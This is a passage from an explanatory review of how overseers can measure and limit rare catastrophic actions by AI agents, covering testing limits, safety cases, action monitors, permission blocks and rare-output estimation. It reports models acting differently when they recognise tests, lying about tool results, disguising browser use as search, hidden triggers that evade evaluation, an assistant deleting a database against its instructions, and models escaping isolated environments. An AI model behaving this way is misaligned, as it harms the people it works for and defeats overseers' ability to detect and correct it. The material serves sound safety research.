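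If the shredding was a rare draw, the overseer can explain why the policy gave it that probability, but there may be no further reason why it happened that day.

### Preventing one irreversible action

To prevent an action, the overseer has to step in before it takes effect. An overseer who knows only the frequencies must give every decision the same one-in-a-million chance of wiping the archive, so the best guess is always that the next decision is harmless. An overseer who acts on that guess will be right 999,999 times in a million but will never step in to prevent a wipe.

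An overseer who knows only the frequencies can therefore either switch the agent off or let it run. Letting it run is sensible only if p is low enough for all the decisions the agent will ever make, so the third premise now depends on the second, which concerns whether the overseer can find out that p is that low.

### How much testing a low rate takes

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a disaster. The highest per-trial disaster probability p that gives this result at least a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, the overseer needs about three million trials without a disaster.

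Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests in which AI models receive harmful requests. A clean result on all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, shows only that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce a clean result 59% of the time. Kaur does not dismiss such tests, since 299 prompts are enough to reduce the chance of a misleading clean result to 5% for harms that occur in 1% of answers.

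The amount of testing needed also grows with use. Suppose the overseer accepts a 1% chance of disaster over n decisions. Then p has to be below about 0.01/n, and the rule of three requires about 300n clean trials, which is 300 times as many decisions as the agent will make in use. The second and third premises therefore conflict, because a disaster common enough to measure with ordinary testing is too common to accept over a long period of use.

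Real tests are usually weaker than the rule suggests, because test writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates and a model's answers to similar prompts are correlated. Kaur gives a standard correction. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 among the answers, the information in a test falls by a factor of 3.4, so three million trials would be as informative as roughly 900,000 independent ones.

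A more basic problem is that clean tests don't bound the rate of harm in real use unless something links the test inputs to the real ones. All the harm might come from inputs that the tests rarely include. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that no evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk when the number of tests multiplied by the chance that a test contains the trigger stays small. With 10,000 tests and a trigger in one input per million, that product is 0.01.

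Searching for a model's failures is more efficient than waiting for them. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of testers can get harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed attempt by the team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. However, the testers have to know both percentages, and to measure the first they need a model they already know is unsafe. A failed attempt is also weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

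### What software engineers concluded

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. To see a single failure, engineers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. The software may respond to each input in a fixed way and still fail at unpredictable times, because the aircraft sends it unpredictable inputs. The limits on testing therefore apply to rare states as well as rare random draws.

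Littlewood and Strigini put the point in terms of belief. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a system work perfectly for a time t₀, the chance that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a million decisions without a failure, there is an even chance that the next million will include one. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the test. Repairs don't solve the problem, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and only another long test would show that it hadn't. The same applies to retraining an AI model after an incident.

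Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. Some AI agents are closer to this case than aircraft were, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once, and three million short trials may be affordable. But somebody still has to judge the results. If an automatic judge wrongly reports a disaster in one harmless trial per thousand, three million trials produce 3,000 false reports to investigate. Returning to their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly observed that cheap simulation had made very long tests feasible, so the doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment and the judge could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what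 testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

Even so, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports no commercial crashes attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, the main aviation standard. That standard relies on a strictly documented development process, in which engineers can trace the code back to written requirements. Nobody can yet trace the billions of numbers inside a language model back to requirements in this way.

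### How AI safety cases deal with the problem

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to justify their development and release decisions.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works through a deliberately naive calculation. It starts with even odds that an AI is misaligned and assumes that a misaligned AI misbehaves on 1% of tasks, independently. About 1,000 clean tests then bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. The calculation is correct, but the result depends on the assumed 1% rate. If a misaligned AI misbehaved on one task in a million, the same 1,000 tests would leave the odds almost even. The paper's own objection is that an AI capable of strategy might behave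 well in tests and badly afterwards.

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability, and a statistical test to check whether a system meets it without access to the system's internals. Their method makes small random changes to an input, records how confident the system is in its best wrong answer, fits a bell curve to those scores and estimates the chance that the system will choose a wrong answer. This takes far fewer trials than waiting for failures, because the curve estimates the part of the distribution that nobody has observed. The curve may be wrong there, just as a softmax fitted to everyday choices may be wrong about rare ones. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a bell curve, and name language models reading text with typing errors as a problem case.

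*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) assigns a probability to the main claim of a safety case, so that developers can see which doubts matter most. Its example is the "inability" argument that a model lacks the skill to assist a serious cyberattack. Such an argument avoids the problem of rare draws, because a model that can't do something won't do it in any number of attempts, but it no longer holds once the model acquires the skill.

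None of this amounts to a measured disaster rate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that even aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure is a target for the argument, not a measurement. It adds that AI alignment lacks past failure rates, systems that stay the same and a workable list of ways to fail. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) similarly describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

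### Checking each action before it takes effect

Knowing how often an agent takes an action doesn't prevent any particular instance of it, so an overseer can put a check between the agent's decision and its effect. A check can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose 30,000 clean trials show that the agent attempts a wipe in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions, and a checker catches all 300 planted attempts, which shows that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. If the agent and checker fail independently, the chance of a wipe is below one in a million per decision. Showing this without the checker would take about three million trials instead of about 30,000.

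Butler and Finelli examined the same reasoning for aircraft, where three separately written programs vote on each output. If each program fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would imply. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the next fail. A message that persuades an AI agent to wipe the archive may well persuade an AI checker too. In the worst case, the checker catches none of the real attempts and the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. Ruling this out takes about as many trials as the overseer hoped to avoid.

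Checking also takes time and attention. Suppose one decision in a million is a real attempt, and a checker wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. A human reviewer then has to look at about 1,000 false alarms for each real attempt, which takes more than 80 hours at five minutes per alarm. A reviewer who has approved the last 900 may not read the next one carefully. Hsu and colleagues would therefore classify an agent by how its reviewers actually behave, so an agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest if the logs show people approving everything by reflex. They recommend planting wrong but harmless proposals to see how many the reviewers catch.

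OpenAI tested a monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal cases in which a model had taken misaligned actions. The monitor caught considerably more of these actions than earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but a replay can only include kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already noticed.

The overseer also has to check an action before the model takes it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which is fast enough to interrupt a long break-in but not a single delete command.

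### Removing the action

If an action has probability p on each of n independent decisions, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero. An instruction or a penalty can make the action less likely, but a softmax at a positive temperature still leaves it some probability. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database even though its instructions forbade this. The command would have failed if the assistant's account had lacked permission to delete databases.

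Hsu and colleagues say that on platforms where bank staff build their own agents, forbidden kinds of action should be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". They sort actions into 12 classes, from reading records, which has no side effects, to moving money, changing access rights and creating more agents. A bank can then permit some classes and block the rest.

A block also changes what the overseer needs to know. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a system rarely fails from evidence that it has no faults, and they call the probability that it has none its "probability of perfection". If the office is 99% sure that a block has no gaps, the chance of a wipe is at most 1% however many decisions the agent makes, whereas with a low failure rate per decision, the chance would grow with the number of decisions.

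A block also prevents the office from using the action for good purposes. If some records do need deleting, a person has to do it. Agents may also reach a forbidden result through permitted steps. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a payment and a third submits it, although none of them could make the payment alone. The block can also fail, since it is software. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), an incident in July 2026 showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain OpenAI's most capable models.

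Removing an option can change how often a capacity-limited agent takes the remaining ones, as Matějka and McKay's example of an added option implies. The overseer should therefore measure the frequencies again after removing an option.

### Making the action reversible

If the office keeps a backup, it can restore a wiped archive with a day's work, and it can budget for that as it does for the clerk's mistakes. Because the loss is reversible, the last of the four tasks becomes like the first, and the action frequencies are useful again.

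A backup takes up storage, and a cancellation period delays every action. Both also depend on someone noticing the mistake in time. Suppose the office keeps deleted files for 30 days and discovers a wrongful deletion only when somebody looks for the file. If people need each file about once every five years, they will discover fewer than 2% of wrongful deletions before the backup expires. To catch most of them, the office would have to keep backups for years or check deletions as they happen.

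Some actions cannot be reversed. Hsu and colleagues class a completed bank transfer as irreversible and a trade within its cancellation period as partly reversible. Nobody can make people forget a published secret. The overseer can only delay committing to irreversible actions, which again means checking them beforehand.

### Using evidence from inside the system

An overseer who can inspect the agent's internals may not have to wait for it to act. If the agent is a program with a recorded seed, the overseer can run a copy first and catch both rare draws and responses to rare states, though this doubles the computation.

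Another approach is to look for the cause of the behaviour in the model's internal activity. Srivastava calculates how many samples are enough to estimate the risk in real use with a probe of this kind:

m ≥ 18·ln(12/η) / (γ²ε²)

Here ε is the permitted error in the estimate, η is the chance of exceeding it, and γ is the quality of the probe. With γ = 1 and η = 0.05, about a million samples are enough for an estimate within one percentage point. For an estimate within one in a million, the formula gives about a hundred trillion. Fewer might be enough, since the formula gives a sufficient number, not the minimum. A probe doesn't automatically make very low rates easy to measure, but it may reveal a hidden trigger that ordinary tests would never set off.

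A mathematical proof would be stronger still, because it covers every input. Levy and Perl note that exact methods require full access to the network and become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. An overseer could more realistically prove something about the small program that blocks the delete command than about the agent that might issue it.

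## Measuring and forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Ordinary testing takes about three million trials without a single occurrence to show that an action is rarer than one in a million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure rare behaviour with fewer trials, or to forecast it from more common behaviour. How well these methods work depends largely on whether the behaviour is rare because the model seldom samples it on a given input or because few inputs trigger it.

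Let p(x) be the probability that a model's reply to input x shows some unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability of x. The overall rate of the behaviour is the average of p(x) over the inputs that the model receives:

overall rate = Σ P(x)p(x)

A behaviour's rate of one in a million can come from rare draws, if its probability p(x) is one in a million on every input x, or from a rare state, if p(x) is 1 for one input in a million and 0 for all the others. Real models mix the two. Sending the same ordinary input three million times would probably reveal the rare draws, but it could not reveal the rare state.

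### The same request, thousands of times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied rarity in the draw. They took 313 plainly worded harmful requests from a standard benchmark and sampled 10,000 replies to each, at temperature 1, from five open models that developers had trained to refuse such requests. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful reply:

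| Model | Greedy decoding | At least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding (sampling at temperature zero) gives the same reply to a request every time, so it doesn't show the other replies the model can produce. Drawing 10,000 samples at temperature 1 is enough to find many of the replies that training has made unlikely. If the probability p(x) of a harmful reply to request x is one in 10,000, those samples have a 63% chance of including at least one.

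The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

Mistakes by the judge could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to fail even for a model that never gave a harmful reply. But if the judge errs equally often on every model's replies, the result for Olmo implies that it wrongly flags at most about 2 in 100,000, which would explain at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B.

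### Making rare replies common, then correcting for it

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce it with importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They draw replies from an altered version of the model, q, which gives harmful replies much more often than the original model, π. They then weight each harmful reply by how much less likely it was under the original:

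p(x) = average, over replies y drawn from q, of [π(y|x)/q(y|x)] × (1 if y is harmful, 0 if not)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 samples and the altered one gives it once in five. In the ideal case, every harmful reply is exactly 2,000 times as likely under the altered model. Then 500 samples from the altered model contain about 100 harmful replies, each of which counts as 1/2,000, and the estimate is 100/(2,000 × 500), or one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful replies. Plain sampling would need more than a million replies to match this precision.

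In practice the weights vary. A harmful reply that is likely under the original model but rare under the altered one has a very large weight, so the estimate jumps whenever such a reply turns up. The altered model must also give some probability to every reply the original can produce, or the method will miss part of the risk without warning. The real saving in samples is therefore smaller. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in replies to harmless questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

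Some of the reported estimates are far below one in a million, too low to confirm with the 10,000 plain samples used as a check. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and it was tested only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

A precise estimate for one request may be of little use for predicting the risk from the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, the chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700 under the riskiest rewording. So behaviour that seems rare because of random sampling can be rare partly because of how the request is worded, and an overseer has to check many inputs as well as many samples.

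### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to cover the inputs that users actually send is to replay them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with a model it has not yet released:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
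2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a grading model count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and use the frequencies as forecasts.
4. After the release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

Each conversation gets a single new reply, so the forecast combines rarity in the input with rarity in the draw and doesn't separate them.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected two errors in the baseline methods. Both errors had made the simulation look better than it was.

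Some of the final figures, per 100,000 replies, are:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it privately doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the releases it studied was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. That forecast also got the direction of change wrong, implying that the behaviour would become rarer.

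Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system. When they replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through the simulation, the rates differed from the real ones, although the model and the users were the same. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

A simple alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation came closer to the true rate in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average log loss was no better. GPT-5.4 often behaved much like its predecessor, which makes that assumption hard to improve on. An overseer most needs a forecast when the rate changes substantially, and the simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

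Misbehaviour rates often varied more over the weeks within a single model than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with a new model. Some of this variation may reflect changes that OpenAI made to the models' instructions, but users also ask for different things at different times.

### The floor of a simulation

OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common than that to be measured, because someone has to notice them first. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They could therefore rule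 out new kinds of misbehaviour above roughly that rate, if their assumption about the audit holds. The evidence for that assumption is one case, in which the audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model with which that behaviour was new.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI therefore presents the method as a supplement to deliberate searches for failures.

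Replaying real conversations does help with another weakness of ordinary tests, that a model may behave well because it recognises them. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each group of conventional tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have effects. Letting an unreleased model delete real files would cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. In a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the agent's tools. When this model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool results, a checking model failed to identify the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

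Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Forecasting beyond the test data

A forecaster has to extrapolate to estimate failure rates below the floor. A test set with no failures is still informative, because some inputs came closer to causing a failure than others, and p(x) measures how close.

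Angell and colleagues use this in a simple way. If F(τ) is the share of inputs with p(x) at or below τ, the chance that at least one of n new inputs exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one tested request in 1,000 has a p(x) above 10%, for example, then 2,000 new requests have an 86% chance of including another. The formula gave accurate predictions for held-out rewordings. But if no tested request has a p(x) above τ, the formula gives a chance of zero, however large n is.

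Jones and colleagues fill this gap with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Their method has five steps:

1. Measure p(x) for each of m test inputs.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the scores. About i/m of all inputs should score at least as high as the i-th highest.
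4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs expected in use. Read off the score and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that among 1,000 test inputs, the tenth-highest p is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. On the fitted line, each tenfold step towards rarer inputs adds the same amount to ψ, which multiplies ln p by the same factor, here 2/3. The line then gives:

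| Inputs that reach this level | p(x) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% | Forecast |

No input in the test looked dangerous, but the forecast is that the riskiest of a million inputs will produce the behaviour about once in 15 tries.

The straight line is an assumption with some theoretical support. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of inputs above a given score falls roughly exponentially as the score rises.

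The same line also helps to forecast two other quantities. One is the share of inputs whose p(x) exceeds a chosen threshold, which picks out inputs that regularly cause the behaviour. The other is the chance that at least one of n replies shows the behaviour,

1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…(1 − p(xₙ))

which also counts rare draws from ordinary inputs, and can be high even if no single input stands out.

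### How accurate the extrapolation is

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from small subsets and compared those forecasts with results from the remaining queries. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling.

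Forecasts of the riskiest of 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores and not just the highest. Underestimates matter because they give developers false confidence. The difference shows why a forecast of rare behaviour should rely on the inputs closest to failure.

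In a more realistic version with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full replies and checked them for useful instructions. Their predictions of whether the highest p(x) would exceed 50% were right three times out of four. They also forecast how often 100,000 sets of instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. These worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, though a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

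The tests covered deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set, and the test inputs always came from the same source as the deployment inputs. Ten data points determine the line, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

### When common inputs say little about rare ones

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts. They used 85,601 WildChat prompts labelled toxic in the dataset and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

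For each of the eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. With 44 test prompts, at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

Some of these errors occur because a kind of input is too rare to appear in the test. Suppose the model handles one prompt in 300 badly. A test set of 44 prompts has an 86% chance of containing no such prompts, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method can predict the rare scores from common inputs alone. A special response to a rare state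 is an extreme case, because it can leave everyday behaviour unchanged.

They split the forecast's error into three main parts:

forecast − truth ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds

The noise comes from having only a few test inputs, and its distribution differs between models only in scale. With the usual way of ranking ten scores, the noise makes forecasts too high on average, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The curvature term arises when the true tail bends away from a straight line, and can push the forecast either way. Missing kinds of input always make the forecast too low.

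### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

Since the last two terms depend on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model rather than the forecaster. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

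The danger is that a model can also make a pessimistic forecast come true by becoming worse. In one trial without safeguards, using the same split as throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a failure rose from 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising an input's risk.

They tried it on a language model that had to keep a password secret and on a small agent that had to cross a grid without falling into rare traps. A gentler version tries to straighten the tail while changing the model as little as possible. On inputs the models had not trained on, the results were:

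| Task | Version | Squared error fell by a factor of | Typical error fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Main | about 60 | about 8 |
| Grid with traps | Main | 14 | 3.7 |
| Password | Gentle | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Toxic prompts | Gentle | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The typical error is the square root of the squared error. In the password task, training the model simply to be safer reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the grid task, ordinary training for reward and the new method both reduced it by a factor of 15, but the new method did better once the researchers corrected each forecast for its average bias.

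The large improvement in the password task is less useful than it looks, because the main version also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level, a forecast could be wrong by a factor of a million without practical consequence. The gentle version tests the idea better. For one set of toxic prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 before gentle training and within a factor of 2 afterward.

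Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of at most 8 billion parameters and scored language models on a single token. Their first attempt with toxic prompts damaged the models so badly that most of the replies they checked consisted of asterisks, and they don't count those results as evidence. Training against a risk score can also make the score unreliable, since a model might learn to start its reply harmlessly and reveal the password later. They checked for this in a version of the password game with 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, and the trained model leaked it in none of its sampled replies.

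A more basic limit is that the training needs examples of the rare inputs. It can bring a known kind of rare failure into line with common ones, but it gives no assurance about triggers missing from those examples.

### Probabilities down to one in a billion

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a cleaner version of the problem, called low probability estimation. A program generates random inputs of a known type, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The model runs at temperature zero, so an output is rare only if the inputs that produce it are rare. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a particular token.

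They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs, which was feasible only because the models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. A token with a probability of one in a billion would still appear only about four times, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are rough.

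"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model produces a particular rare token on random inputs. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the fact that those inputs were sought out. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such an input. The better version of it records the model's internal activity on random inputs, splits each record into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the token. The count is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

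Importance sampling gave better estimates than the internal approach, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider the internal approach promising, because some triggers may be impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard way of scrambling data. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but one can estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random. An AI that misbehaved only on seeing a secret code would pose the same difficulty, and an overseer whose method depended on finding the code would conclude that the AI was safe.

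Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, worked on the same tiny models and the same range of probabilities. Importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Their own method splits a rare event into a chain of more likely ones:

P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(event | last level)

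A probability of one in a billion can be split into nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, which is easy to measure. The levels measure how close the model's internal activity is to producing the token. The method therefore avoids searching through text, but it relies on an approximate description of how that activity varies.

Which method is best turned out to depend on which errors matter more. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate q of a true probability p with

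p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Under this score, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets only 1.4. The older internal method, which tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, did better than the new one on this score. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both directions about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. An overseer worried about a catastrophe would probably prefer the method that overestimates, even if its typical estimate is less accurate.

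### Rare behaviour in models that only answer queries

An overseer often has no access to a model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present RARETRAP, a method that needs only prompts and replies. They used it to measure how often ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write at extreme length. They also measured how often the open models get stuck repeating themselves. These failures waste money but are otherwise mostly harmless.

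RARETRAP also works through a chain of levels. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, about a tenth of prompts led to at least 878 tokens of output. Among those prompts, a tenth led to at least 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of those to at least 8,118. About a third of the prompts at that level reached 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives a probability of about 1 in 3,000 for a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and plain sampling would have produced about one such reply in the same number.

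The open models ran at temperature zero, so a behaviour was rare in them only because few inputs produced it. The two commercial models used their providers' usual random sampling, so their estimates also include behaviour that an input produces only in rare samples.

The results apply to an artificial set of prompts defined by a second language model. Replacing the second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the probability of an extremely long reply fell from 55% to 0.9%. The prompts evidently differ from ordinary messages, since a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones for Claude. Eshra and colleagues therefore say the figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They checked four of their settings against plain sampling and the results agreed well,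 but they have not validated the method for much rarer behaviour.

### How predictable the tail can become

The studies reach very different depths, and they reach the greatest depth only for the smallest models:

| Study | Where the rarity lies | What it measured or forecast | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Draw | Rates of about 1 in 10,000 for a fixed request | Five open models |
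| Williams and colleagues | Both | Rates down to about 1 in 200,000 in real use | GPT-5 series |
| Jones and colleagues | Both | The riskiest of up to 90,000 inputs | Claude 3 and 3.5 |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Input | The riskiest of about 900 to 2,000 inputs, after training | Up to 8 billion parameters |
| Eshra and colleagues | Input, or both for commercial models | Rates down to about 1 in 4,000 on artificial prompts | Ten open and two commercial models |
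| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Input | Rates down to 1 in a billion on random text | One to four layers |

An office that accepts a 1% chance of losing its archive over a million decisions needs the rate of loss per decision to be below about 1 in 100 million. That is 500 times lower than the lowest rate a deployment simulation can measure. Extrapolation could in principle reach rates that low, since Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts over a similar range. But their average error was a factor of about 50, so the office would need a forecast of around 1 in 5 billion to allow for an error that size. It would also have to assume that the agent doesn't respond in a special way to some untested input, which extrapolation from common inputs can't check.

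Failures on rare inputs are therefore most predictable when they are stronger versions of failures on common ones. Developers can encourage this pattern through training, for the kinds of input they know about. For hidden triggers, the most promising evidence would come from inside the model, but researchers have so far tested methods that use such evidence only on tiny models and simple events.

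Elicitation probabilities could also help an overseer with single actions if the risk comes from a few inputs. The overseer could estimate p(x) for each message before the model answers it, and hold back the messages with high values. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest value during use as an early warning. Taking 500 samples per message would multiply the computation several hundredfold, so the method would suit only high-stakes decisions. It would not help with rare outputs that are equally likely after every message.
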